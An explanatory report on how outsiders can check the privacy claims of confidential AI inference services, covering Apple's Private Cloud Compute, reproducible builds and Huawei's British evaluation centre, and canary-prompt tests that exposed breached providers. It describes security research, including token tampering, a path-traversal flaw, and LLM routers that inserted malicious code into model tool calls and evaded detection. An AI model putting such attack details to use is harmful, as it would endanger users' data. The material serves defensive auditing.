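The phone enforces part of the transparency requirement. Suppose the load balancer offers the phone three servers, A, B and C. A and B run a release whose measurement is in Apple's public log. Somebody has added a line of code on C that saves prompts.

A and B pass the attestation check described earlier, but C fails. The phone encrypts the prompt with a fresh key, then makes one encrypted copy of that key for A and another for B. The phone makes no copy for C, so C cannot read the prompt even if somebody forwards it the whole message.

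Apple's phones do this check themselves, like WhatsApp's app and unlike phones that use Google's Private AI Compute.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) states this rule as two conditions that must both hold: the attestation is valid, and the measurement is in the log. Neither condition concerns what the server software does, so somebody still has to examine it. Apple also writes the phone software that checks the two conditions.

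### What Apple publishes

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes most of the material that outsiders can use.

| Material | What outsiders get | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | Binaries of every production release, including firmware that Apple had never before released unencrypted | Apple may wait up to 90 days after logging a release |
| Source code | Selected components, such as the code that checks attestations and the filter for outgoing log entries | A licence that allows only limited use |
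| Research environment | The server software in a virtual machine, on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory | A modified start-up process and demonstration models |
| Bug bounty | Maximum rewards of $50,000 to $1 million, depending on the kind of flaw | Apple judges each report |

Because of the licence, the source code is publicly inspectable but not open-source.

Phones can trust a release as soon as it is in the log, so a release may handle prompts for up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it. Apple has to publish sooner if the related software updates come out before then. The delay can postpone discovery of a bad release, but researchers would see from the log that a binary was missing. Trail of Bits asked Meta for a similar limit.

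The research environment lets outsiders start a release, send it prompts, and change or debug the software. Anyone with a suitable Mac could crash the program and search for traces of a prompt, which NCC Group's consultants could not do at Google. This would test a copy of the server rather than one of Apple's live machines, which have different hardware and run Apple's production models.

Apple also gave outside auditors early access to the research environment in 2024, but it did not name them or report their findings in its announcement. The accounting firm EY has examined how Apple sets up its servers, and Apple (2026) publishes the resulting assurance report.

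Apple does not publish the complete source code or make its builds reproducible, so outsiders cannot confirm that the published source code matches the binaries. The binaries also lack symbols (the programmers' names for functions and variables), which makes them much harder to read.

### What five researchers found on the phone's side

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) set out to learn whether Apple's devices follow the published protocol and whether any undocumented settings affect privacy. They also wanted to send their own requests to the service, measure how good its model is, and find out whether the model is Apple's.

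The researchers turned off some of a Mac mini's security protections to watch its programs exchange data. When they asked the Notes app to summarize a text, one program determined whether the Mac could handle the job, and another checked the server's attestation and sent the request. They then confirmed that the process worked the same way on an iPhone for security research.

The devices did use the published protocol, but users get no notice when a request goes to the cloud and cannot choose to use only the models on the device. Dittmar and colleagues list the Mail app's automatic previews as running on the device, which contradicts their claim that all of a user's emails go to the servers once the user turns on Apple's AI features. Only the app's separate summary and smart reply functions use the cloud.

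They also found surprises in the tokens that a device uses to prove it may use the service. Apple issues each device a long-lived token with a blind signature, so it cannot later link the token to the user. The device exchanges this token through the relay for a batch of one-time tokens. Each request then carries a one-time token, which Apple's gateway can read, and the long-lived token, encrypted for the server that will answer.

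The number in each one-time token is a fingerprint of the long-lived token combined with a random value called a salt. Anyone who holds both tokens and the salt can work out which requests came from the same device, though not whose device it is. Apple gives all three only to the server that answers the request, so the flaw is minor as long as that server deletes them.

Dittmar and colleagues then altered the tokens stored on their own Macs and watched how the live service reacted.

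| Change | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combine tokens from two different devices | The server refuses, because Apple's documentation describes a check that they belong together | It answered |
| Use expired one-time tokens | The service refuses | It refused |
| Use a one-time token again | The service refuses | The same token worked two to five times |
| Blank out the whole long-lived token | The server refuses | It refused |
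| Blank out only the signature on the long-lived token | The server refuses, because the published source code checks the signature | It answered |

None of these tests exposed anyone's messages. The tokens mostly protect Apple against people who overuse a free service, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. A forged long-lived token could become more useful if Apple starts using these tokens to block abusers, which its documentation allows.

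The signature result matters mainly as evidence about public code, because someone who read the source code would have found the check and reasonably concluded that the servers perform it. Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but is switched off. A setting could explain this, since Apple's security guide has a chapter on properties that Apple can configure while the servers run, but the study does not establish the cause.

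Dittmar and colleagues reported the flaws to Apple before publication. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

### Does the service remember earlier requests?

The researchers also built a chat program that sent each question without any of the earlier conversation. If an answer had drawn on a previous question, the server must have kept that question. They found no such answers and present this as support for Apple's privacy claim. The result rules out a service that uses old prompts in its answers, but a server that saved every prompt without using it would have given the same answers. Inspecting the server software gives better evidence of whether prompts are saved.

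Between December 2025 and early March 2026, the researchers ran standard knowledge tests on the model. It scored somewhat below Apple's published results in the test format Apple used in 2024. It did better when it could reason step by step, but still trailed Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest rival on a public leaderboard, by about 17% to 23%. It also answered moral dilemmas differently from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, which they took as a sign that Apple had trained its own model.

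Apple offers no interface through which outside programs can query the service, so the researchers had to weaken the security of their Macs to reach it. Apple limited each long-lived token to about 1,000 requests a day and sometimes disabled one for a month or two after far fewer requests, so they had to gather tokens from several devices in their lab. They also complained that without complete source code, reproducible builds or symbols, they had to reverse-engineer the programs to check whether Apple had implemented its own specification.

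### A missing check in the program that sets up servers

Selmanaj studied the server software in Apple's research environment and found a flaw, CVE-2026-20685, in darwin-init, the first program that runs when a server starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains how the flaw arose.

Darwin-init runs with full administrator rights. It fetches the server's settings, downloads the rest of the software in bundles, then unpacks and installs them. Some bundles are archives, single files that contain many others, each labelled with a name and a location. A safe unpacking program rejects any label that points outside the destination folder. Darwin-init did not check the labels, so a malicious archive could place files elsewhere on the server's disk before the services that protect the running system had started.

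Two other safeguards might have stopped this. The published source code includes a function whose name indicates that it validates the settings for these bundles, but the function is empty. The settings can also include a fingerprint for each bundle, which would reveal an altered archive, but Apple had made the fingerprint optional.

Selmanaj used the flaw in the research environment to send a server's logs to an outside machine. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs included the app that sent a request, the type of task, a request identifier, data for grouping devices, the length of the prompt and answer, and how long the server took. An attacker could have learned that someone's email app had sent a long text for processing, but apparently not what the text said. Apple's source code reportedly marks some of this data as unsuitable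 for public logs.

Attestation would not have revealed the change. It covered the approved software but not files on the writable part of the disk, which could change how a program behaved. A phone therefore could not tell a server with diverted logs from an untouched one. Trail of Bits had found a similar flaw at WhatsApp, where servers loaded settings after the processor had taken the attestation measurement.

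According to MITRE's official record of 18 May, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), only someone in a "privileged network position" could have used the flaw. The likely attackers were an insider or someone who had already broken into the network that supplies the servers. An ordinary user could not have triggered it with a prompt. Selmanaj did not test the flaw on Apple's live servers, and the record listed no known attacks.

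Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3. Apple's description of the fix mentions only better checking of file locations, so the measurement may still exclude the writable part of the disk. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assigned the severity score of 6.5 out of 10, although Cyber Security News attributes it to Apple.

The $150,000 reward reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) equals the maximum in Apple's 2024 table for exposing sensitive user data from a privileged network position. Apple evidently took the flaw seriously even though it exposed data about requests and not the prompts themselves.

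### What the source code added

The empty function is easy to spot in source code because its name describes a check that its body doesn't perform. A compiler may reduce such a function to a single instruction or remove it. Someone with only the binary could still notice that the server never validates these settings, but would have no hint that Apple had planned to validate them.

The unpacking code is another example. The source code lists four options by name, and anyone who knows the archive library can see that the library's safety options are missing. The compiler combines the four options into one number, 102. A skilled analyst can look up what that number means but first has to suspect that it matters.

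Dittmar and colleagues also learned from source code the purpose of the salt in the one-time tokens and the format of the messages their chat program needed. But if they had not tested the live service, they would have drawn a false conclusion from the code about the signature check.

Selmanaj also needed the binaries to show, in the research environment, that the flaw worked in software Apple had released. A complete set of binaries also makes it harder to hide something in an unpublished component. When Apple publishes only part of the source code, it decides which components outsiders can read easily, much as a company that commissions an audit decides what the auditor sees.

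### AI tools for reading binaries

AI is making binaries easier to read. A compiler usually discards most of the information about what kind of data a function accepts and returns. Without that information, an analyst may see that one function calls another but not whether the call passes a date, a password or a whole message.

In *Exposing Hidden Interfaces*, Kharlamova, Sun and Yu (2026) present MOTIF, a system that recovers what functions in undocumented parts of macOS accept and return. A language model uses ordinary analysis tools to look up details in the binary and proposes a description of each function. Another program checks the proposal against the rules of the programming language and reports any errors to the model, which then tries again. On a test set of public Apple components, for which Apple publishes the correct descriptions, MOTIF recovered 86% of them, compared with 15%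 for conventional tools.

Descriptions like these can point to security holes. In a test version of macOS, researchers reconstructed a hidden interface in a component called StorageKit and found that it let a restricted app run commands outside the app's restrictions. Apple fixed the problem before the final release.

The 86% figure probably overstates how well MOTIF would do on Private Cloud Compute. The test used public components, and the language model may have seen their documentation during training. MOTIF works on programs written in Objective-C, an older language, but Apple wrote important parts of its AI servers in Swift. Knowing what a function accepts is also only a first step towards finding a mistake in it.

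*REBENCH* (April 2026), a broader test using 96 software projects compiled for several kinds of processor, however, found that language models still had difficulty recovering names and data types from binaries without symbols. AI has improved since then, so this result may already be out of date.

AI appears to be speeding up the search for flaws in Apple's products more generally. In September 2026 Apple fixed 273 vulnerabilities across its operating systems and other software, and Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) connected the large number with AI-assisted discovery. It did not say how many researchers had found by analysing binaries.

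Better tools would be especially useful here because Apple keeps releasing new software. A researcher could have an AI system compare each release with the last one and flag new code that stores or sends data. The system could recover much of what the code does, but not the programmers' comments, because the compiler discards them. In WhatsApp's source code, one such comment marked an exception for removal.

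### Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some new AI features on Google Cloud, the first time Private Cloud Compute would run outside Apple's own data centres. Apple and Google had jointly developed a new generation of models using technology from Google's Gemini, and the most demanding tasks needed Nvidia GPUs. Apple is also keeping its existing servers.

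On Apple's own servers, one company designs the chip, writes the software and runs the building. The Google Cloud machines add three hardware vendors:

- Intel makes the main processors, which use TDX.
- Nvidia makes the Blackwell GPUs that run the models, using its confidential computing mode.
- Google makes the Titan security chip, which checks that the machine starts correctly, and operates the data centres.

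Apple still approves all the software, and its devices reject anything else. For any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over, Apple requires evidence that depends on at least two independent vendors. Google therefore could not forge that evidence with its Titan chip alone, although it could do so in its own Private AI Compute. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system, so that someone could notice a swapped machine.

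This makes users depend on more companies, firmware and supply chains, a drawback that *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* also points out. Evidence from a second vendor helps against a forged statement, but not against a flaw in one vendor's chip that leaks data from a machine running the approved software.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data. If the design works, Google has no readable prompts to hand over. But Google controls the building and could be pressured to tamper with the machines, so the hardware record matters more than it did in Apple's own data centres.

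The plan for the host software, which runs underneath the protected virtual machines, goes further than Apple's earlier practice. Many confidential computing systems treat the host as untrusted, but Apple includes it in the trusted computing base because a malicious host might still learn something from, for example, the timing of operations. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed an open-source host for this purpose. Their announcement doesn't link to the code or name a licence.

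### What Apple has delivered on Google Cloud

Apple promised in June to publish all the binaries for the Google Cloud machines, provide research tools, and update its security guide later in the year. It also offered access to live servers in a special research mode through its bounty programme, which its 2024 announcements had not included. This access could let outsiders observe how the real hardware behaves, which they cannot do with a virtual machine on a Mac.

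These were still plans when Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, spoke at a conference that month. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that researchers "will receive" the binaries, tools and live systems. Krstić also presented a scale for cloud AI security that Apple devised, and its top level closely resembles Apple's own design. The scale runs from level 0, where users rely mostly on a policy, to level 3, which adds defences against hardware tampering and attacks that infer data indirectly.

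In July, InfoQ still listed the updated guide as planned for later in 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company documents, saved the guide's front page on 14 August and still showed that version after its last check on 21 October. The page listed no chapter on Google Cloud. It is unclear whether Apple has since released the binaries, the research tools or access to the live machines.

The same contents page lists other new material for researchers to study, including chapters on image generation, speech, and the analysis of home security video. ConductAtlas' copy also shows a chapter on an assistant that holds conversations and keeps a limited amount of information between requests. In 2024 Apple described a simpler arrangement, in which a server answers a single request and then deletes everything.

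The wait for the Google Cloud binaries and tools matters because the service started before all its protections were in place. Apple said in June that it would introduce them gradually over a summer preview period. Until the binaries and tools are available, outsiders cannot check which protections the early machines had.

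## Matching source code to the software that runs: Huawei in Britain and a study of TEE builds

Apple publishes some of the source code for its AI servers, but outsiders cannot confirm that the servers' binaries were built from it. An auditor who reads secret source code has the same problem. If nobody can match the code to the program on the server, the reader may have checked code that the server doesn't run.

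The most direct solution is to recompile the source code and compare the result with the fingerprint in the server's attestation report. This works only if the build is reproducible.

A British security centre spent about ten years trying to match Huawei's source code to the equipment in the country's phone networks. In 2026, researchers tested how many projects that use trusted execution environments (TEEs) let outsiders match the source code to the software that runs.

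### How one date makes an honest build look altered

Suppose a company compiles its server program on 3 June, and the compiler writes the day of the month into the binary. In this simplified example, the program's instructions are the digits 472, followed by the day, 03, so the binary is 47203. Dividing the binary by 97 leaves a remainder of 61, which serves as its fingerprint.

A researcher compiles the same source code on 5 June and gets the binary 47205, whose fingerprint is 63. This differs from the company's fingerprint, 61, even though the company has been honest. If the company had secretly changed an instruction, its binary might have been 48203, with the fingerprint 91, and the researcher would also have seen a mismatch. In this example 61 is close to 63, but with a real fingerprint function, similar binaries would not have similar fingerprints.

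The company can fix this by telling the compiler which date to write, such as the date of the last change to the source code (here, 1 June). Many open-source projects support a standard setting for this, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH.

| Build | Binary with the real date | Fingerprint | Binary with the fixed date | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's, from the published source | 47203 | 61 | 47201 | 59 |
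| Researcher's, from the same source | 47205 | 63 | 47201 | 59 |
| Company's, with a secret change | 48203 | 91 | 48201 | 89 |

With the date fixed, the two honest builds match and the altered one stands out.

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) sorts 422 documented problems by cause. Dates are the most common cause, with 127 problems. Random values account for 71, and the names of the folders in which programmers compile the code account for 68. A different version of the compiler or of a library the code uses can also change the binary, so developers have to keep all these inputs the same from one build to the next.

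Developers can make software reproducible. Bitcoin's developers did so with their main program in 2011, so that nobody could slip in code that steals users' coins. By November 2023, after about ten years of work, 95.2% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, were reproducible on ordinary PCs. A complete server image is harder because it combines many packages, and one mismatch changes the image's fingerprint. If an image had 100 packages and each independently had a 95% chance of matching, the whole image would match less than 1% of the time.

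In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson explained how an altered compiler could insert malicious code into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. If researchers all used that compiler to build a program, their fingerprints would match even though the program was malicious.

### Forty people with Huawei's source code

Huawei, a Chinese company, has supplied equipment for Britain's phone and broadband networks since the 2000s. To manage the risk to national security, the government and the company agreed in 2010 to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its first obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security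 Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, a government review had concluded that the centre was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers.

This was a permanent audit with far more time than the firms had at Meta or Google. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the network operators. They tested products in isolation and in copies of the operators' networks.

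The plan had always included a check that the source code in Banbury matched the software running in the networks. The centre called this "binary equivalence". A rebuilt binary could differ from the one in use, as long as the staff could explain every difference.

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's head office had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. In its 2018 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board noted that every new package contained more code than before. The centre's staff had therefore spent about six years examining an incomplete copy. During that time, in March 2015, the Board had concluded that the centre was meeting its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated.

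Rebuilding a program also tests whether the auditor has all of its source code. A compiler usually stops when a required file is missing, whereas a person can read the code for years without noticing.

### Why the full source code still did not match

Once the centre had all the code, the way Huawei compiled its products became the main obstacle. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) lists what the staff found:

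- The virtual machines that Huawei used for compiling were not clean at the start. Many contained source code left over from earlier builds.
- Some compilers were long out of support, and some gave different results depending on the settings of the computer.
- Huawei had several copies of some components, and copies with the same version number could differ significantly.

The centre had described many of these problems in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

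As a pilot, Huawei and the centre then tried to make four products rebuildable. By the 2018 report they had succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment. However, no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that they could not use. By the end of 2018 the centre had not finished checking the other three products.

In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board offered only "limited assurance", citing the missing link between source code and installed software as one reason. In 2019 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led this work, advised that the assurance would stay limited until Huawei fundamentally changed its build process. The missing link mattered for ordinary bugs as well as for hidden code. If the staff found a flaw in one build, the Board could not be confident that Huawei had also repaired it in another. Operators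 often had different builds of the same product; in 2019 Britain's four operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station.

The accounting firm EY checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's head office, and in 2018 it reported no major concerns. Its audit excluded the quality of the technical work, so it could not have revealed that the source code did not match the software in use. Huawei's funding does not seem to have softened the centre's findings, which were blunt, but the centre still could not tell what was running in the networks.

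Huawei (2019) said that the Board's report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. The Board's findings support only a narrower claim, that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Reading the source code could not have ruled out a backdoor in the installed software, because that software might have been built from different code.

### Eight matching builds

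The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the centre eventually verified eight product builds, which gave confidence that its staff had inspected the software those products ran. But Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain, not through its normal release process, and the NCSC doubted that it would last.

Overall assurance stayed limited even for equipment whose software matched its source code, because the code was poor. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in broadband products, and one of Huawei's fixes introduced another major problem. The Board had warned a year earlier that a proven link to the source code "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

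The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* again gives a figure of eight, for builds that Huawei supplied during 2020. It is unclear whether these were the same builds. Huawei also promised matching source code for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it kept that promise. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a Telegraph report that the government had published no Oversight Board annual report since 2021.

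### How many TEE projects can outsiders rebuild?

Huawei's products were old, complicated and not designed for this kind of check. Projects that use TEEs ought to do better, since remote attestation is meant to show outsiders which software is running. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

The researchers started with 232 entries from a public list of open-source projects for SGX, an older Intel TEE that usually protects a single program. They added 35 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They then dropped projects that did not run in a TEE, had been inactive since January 2020, or could not be bought without contacting the seller. That left 115 projects.

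To attempt a match, an outsider needs the source code and either a reference measurement or a release binary from which to calculate one. Most of the 115 projects failed at this stage, because 59 published only source code, seven published only a reference, and 22 published neither.

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| In the study | 115 |
| Published source code and a reference | 27 |
| Compiled successfully | 25 |
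| Matched with public instructions alone | 7 |
| Matched after the developers helped | 3 more |

For ten of the projects, or 8.7%, outsiders could therefore match the source code to the software that runs. One of the ten is the service that the messaging app Signal uses to find which of a user's contacts have accounts, so a match is possible for software with many users.

The overall figure is somewhat worse than the figure for commercial services because about a quarter of the projects were academic prototypes, none of which matched. Among the rest, 12% matched. The sample also consists mostly of SGX projects, while the AI services described earlier generally protect whole virtual machines with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Four of the 15 SEV-SNP projects and none of the three TDX projects matched, but these numbers are too small to show that one technology is better than another. The four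 matches do contradict one developer's claim to the researchers that reproducibility was "virtually impossible to guarantee" for whole virtual machines.

### What stopped the other builds from matching

The researchers contacted the developers of the 20 projects that they could not match on their own. Nine teams replied, according to the study's list of projects, though its text gives lower response rates. Their answers explained these nine failures:

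| Cause | Projects | Match afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| The binary contained the name of the folder used for compiling | CCF | Yes |
| The instructions left out required software | Gramine | Yes |
| The instructions left out build settings | Marblerun | Yes |
| Each build created a new security certificate | MongoDB-SGX, Nginx-SGX | No |
| Required software was no longer available | Safeheron Arweave, SGXSSE | No |
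| The official build used a secret key | Secret Network (SGX version) | No |
| The developers no longer knew everything the build required | Ternoa | No |

None of these was a timestamp, although several developers mentioned timestamps in interviews. Most were just as mundane. CCF is Microsoft software that runs behind one of the company's cloud record-keeping services. The researchers compiled it without trouble but got the wrong fingerprint until the developers told them to use a folder called /_w/CCF. Gramine's instructions named one version of Linux, but its developers had built the official release on another, with particular libraries and compiler settings.

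Secret Network had a more serious problem. It publishes its source code and promises users that others cannot view their data, but its SGX release depended on a key that only the developers had, so users had to trust the developers that the published code was the code in use. The newer SEV-SNP version fixed this, and the researchers matched it to the published code. The TDX version reports five measurements instead of one. Two matched and three did not, and the developers did not reply.

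The cause is unknown for the 11 projects whose developers never answered. The researchers studied two of them closely. For one, Mystikos, they recovered the original folder name from the binary and compiled the code again in a folder with that name, but the result still didn't match. Comparing fingerprints shows only that two builds differ, so without the original build computer the researchers had to test possible causes one at a time.

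### Why developers leave it undone

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers. Only one said that reproducibility was a priority, and that developer's team will not release a version that fails the test. Seven of the 12 understood "reproducible" differently, to mean that other people could repeat a project's published results.

One team did the work in five to six weeks with one full-time employee. Tools such as Nix and Bazel help by identifying every input by its fingerprint, so that a library cannot change unnoticed. Three of the seven non-academic projects that mainly used such tools matched, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build tool. The tools may not explain the whole difference, because teams that care about matching may also be more likely to choose them. Docker, which packages a program with the software it needs to run, is more popular but helps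 less on its own. One developer pointed out that an update command inside a Docker build installs whatever version is current that day.

Publishing source code can also create a risk. One developer noted that releasing the new code after an urgent security fix lets attackers study the flaw before all users have installed the fix.

Customers give companies little reason to make releases that can be checked against source code. The developer whose team blocks unmatched releases said that customers like the idea until they learn what checking involves, and then would settle for a tick in a box. But not every customer has to check, because a few skilled people can rebuild each release and publish the fingerprint they get. Drexel and colleagues do this for Arch Linux, another free operating system, with a refurbished desktop PC. Independent rebuilders are still rare, and the project that promotes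 reproducible builds runs most of them.

### When nobody can rebuild the program

Meta's builds are not yet reproducible. A company in that position can publish signed build records, let researchers inspect the binary or have an auditor witness the build. In a cloud service, all three methods still need attestation to show which binary the server runs. Britain's phone operators had Huawei's software on their own equipment, but a chatbot user cannot copy the software from the server.

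In a **witnessed build**, the auditor reads the source code, watches the company compile it and publishes a fingerprint of the resulting binary. Users have to trust the auditor, who in turn has to trust the company's build computer. That is risky, because a witness could have watched one of Huawei's build machines compile the right source code without knowing what the leftover files had added to the binary.

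A more careful auditor would compile the code on a clean computer of its own and give the company the binary to install. The company could not add hidden code after the review, and the source code could stay secret. But the auditor would have to repeat the work for every release, which is expensive for a service that changes every week.

**Signed build records.** The company's build system can automatically sign a statement that a specific version of the source code produced a binary with a specific fingerprint. This works for any number of releases, but the signature proves only who made the statement. If the operator controls the build system and the key, users still have to trust the operator. A public, append-only ledger of these records would at least preserve a false one as evidence.

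Wilde and colleagues also describe "attestable builds", a proposal by Hugenroth and colleagues to run the build inside a TEE. The hardware then signs the record of the build, so instead of trusting the operator's staff, users trust the chip maker and the program that controls the build.

**Inspection of the binary.** Researchers can analyse the program that runs directly, as they can with Apple's releases. Their conclusions do not depend on the source code, so nobody has to vouch that it matches the program. Users rely instead on the researchers' skill, and the work is slow and must be repeated for each release.

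| Method | Whom users have to trust | Work for each release |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build of public code | The makers of the compiler, and at least one honest person among those who rebuild it | Little, mostly computer time |
| Auditor watches the company's build | The auditor and the company | A visit by the auditor |
| Auditor compiles the code itself | The auditor and the makers of the compiler | A new build by the auditor |
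| Record signed by the operator | The operator | Almost none |
| Record signed by a TEE | The chip maker and the author of the build program | Almost none |
| Inspection of the binary | The researchers who analyse it | Weeks of expert work, or less with good AI tools |

If a company wants to keep its source code secret, having an auditor compile the code is probably the best substitute for public checks, provided the company can afford an auditor for every release. A company that already publishes its code has less excuse for relying on an auditor, because it could spend a few weeks making the build reproducible, and then outsiders could check every later release without its help.

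## Phala, NEAR AI and Venice: open-source services with few professional audits

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell private AI processing that outsiders can examine far more closely than Meta's or Google's. Phala and NEAR AI run models inside TEEs on open-source software, and anyone can look at the attestation evidence. Venice, a reseller, offers an encrypted mode built on the same software. But almost no professional auditors had read the code. In November 2026, Phala and NEAR AI both reported break-ins, and a researcher reported a weakness in Venice's encryption that four earlier reviews had missed.

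### One professional audit

Miller, who reviews private AI services as a volunteer, knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three. In 2025 the firm zkSecurity audited dstack, the open-source software that Phala's and NEAR AI's services run on. Venice's encrypted mode therefore depends on it too. An audit of dstack doesn't cover the program that runs the model or the settings each provider chooses, both of which mattered in November.

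The companies didn't pay independent researchers to look for flaws either. Miller knows of no private AI provider of this kind with a bug bounty that covers its service, while Apple offers up to $1 million for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute.

Other small providers are in the same position. jer and extro write that nobody outside sol pbc has audited the design of its private processing or rebuilt its server image. The company plans to arrange both after it fixes the gaps it already knows about, which means auditors won't spend paid time on known problems. But customers are already using the service before either check has been done.

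### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Anyone can test a provider for prompt leaks without seeing its code. The tester hides a secret in a prompt, such as the password to an empty account, and watches for anyone using it. Security engineers call such a secret a canary token. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to the account, so a login means that somebody has read the prompt.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, used this method on a large scale. Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, as Moore reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Each prompt contained its own web link and login details, including keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked but opened only empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. Because each key appeared in only one prompt, Dragos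 could trace an attempt to the model, the route and the privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

Requests often pass through several companies before they reach a model. To map these routes, Dragos included a link to an image in its requests, which revealed the address of any system that opened it. It also sent slightly faulty requests, because each company on the route wraps the next one's error message in its own. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

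Attackers had broken into three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest theft, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred keys during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole every request. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more passwords and tried to create users of their own. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) puts the total at tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The providers were also handling real customers' requests at the time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

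Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos therefore thinks the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, a zero-retention setting could not have protected those requests, since it only limits what the provider keeps. In the other two breaches, the stolen prompts included some that Dragos had marked for zero retention.

Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI processing offered models at the lowest price and recorded the requests they received, so data also leaked without a break-in. One person, using a Mac and a home internet connection in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to a server as its administrator, typing each attempt by hand.

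Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had already used planted keys on a smaller scale, in a test of 28 paid and 400 free routers, which are services that pass requests on to AI providers. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software (Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*). The cryptocurrency news site Live Bitcoin News reports that seventeen routers touched the planted AWS keys (*llm routers are stealing crypto what this study found*).

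### How much does silence prove?

Suppose a tester sends 10,000 prompts to one provider, each containing a secret, and nobody uses any of the secrets. How reassuring this is depends on how often a thief would both copy a prompt and try its secret. If a thief copies one prompt in 1,000 and tries one in ten of the secrets they find, each test prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm. If the prompts are independent, the tester has about a 37% chance of missing this thief (0.9999 to the power of 10,000).

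The table gives the chance that no alarm sounds for other rates and for smaller and larger tests.

| Prompts whose secret a thief copies and tries | 1,000 test prompts | 10,000 test prompts | 100,000 test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| None, because the thief only reads | 100% | 100% | 100% |

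The same arithmetic limits what the tester can conclude. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a test with 10,000 prompts would detect nothing only about 5% of the time, so a tester who detects nothing can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But on a service that handles a million prompts a day, 3 in 10,000 is 300 prompts a day, and a thief who tries only one in ten of the secrets they copy could be copying 3,000.

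The calculation assumes that thefts are spread evenly over time, which is often wrong. If an attacker copies everything for one hour in a 30-day month, a tester who sends all 10,000 prompts within one randomly chosen hour has only a 1 in 720 chance of choosing the hour when the copying happens. Sending one prompt every hour would guarantee that the attacker copies one of them, and would take only 720 prompts.

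It also assumes that a thief cannot tell test prompts from real ones. Two of the malicious routers in the Santa Barbara study attacked only under certain conditions, apparently to avoid detection, and a careful thief could similarly avoid using an AWS key that looks planted.

The bottom row matters most for privacy claims. A provider that breaks its promise and stores prompts, whether for training or in a forgotten log, has no reason to try the AWS keys in them. A test with planted keys would therefore never detect the storage, however many prompts the tester sent.

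### What an opened link proves

The use of a planted key is hard to explain innocently. An opened link is weaker evidence because security software often opens links automatically to check for threats. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that Dragos also recorded large US providers fetching links after a request.

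One Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of these prompts, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people opened it on three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so somebody must have had the rest.

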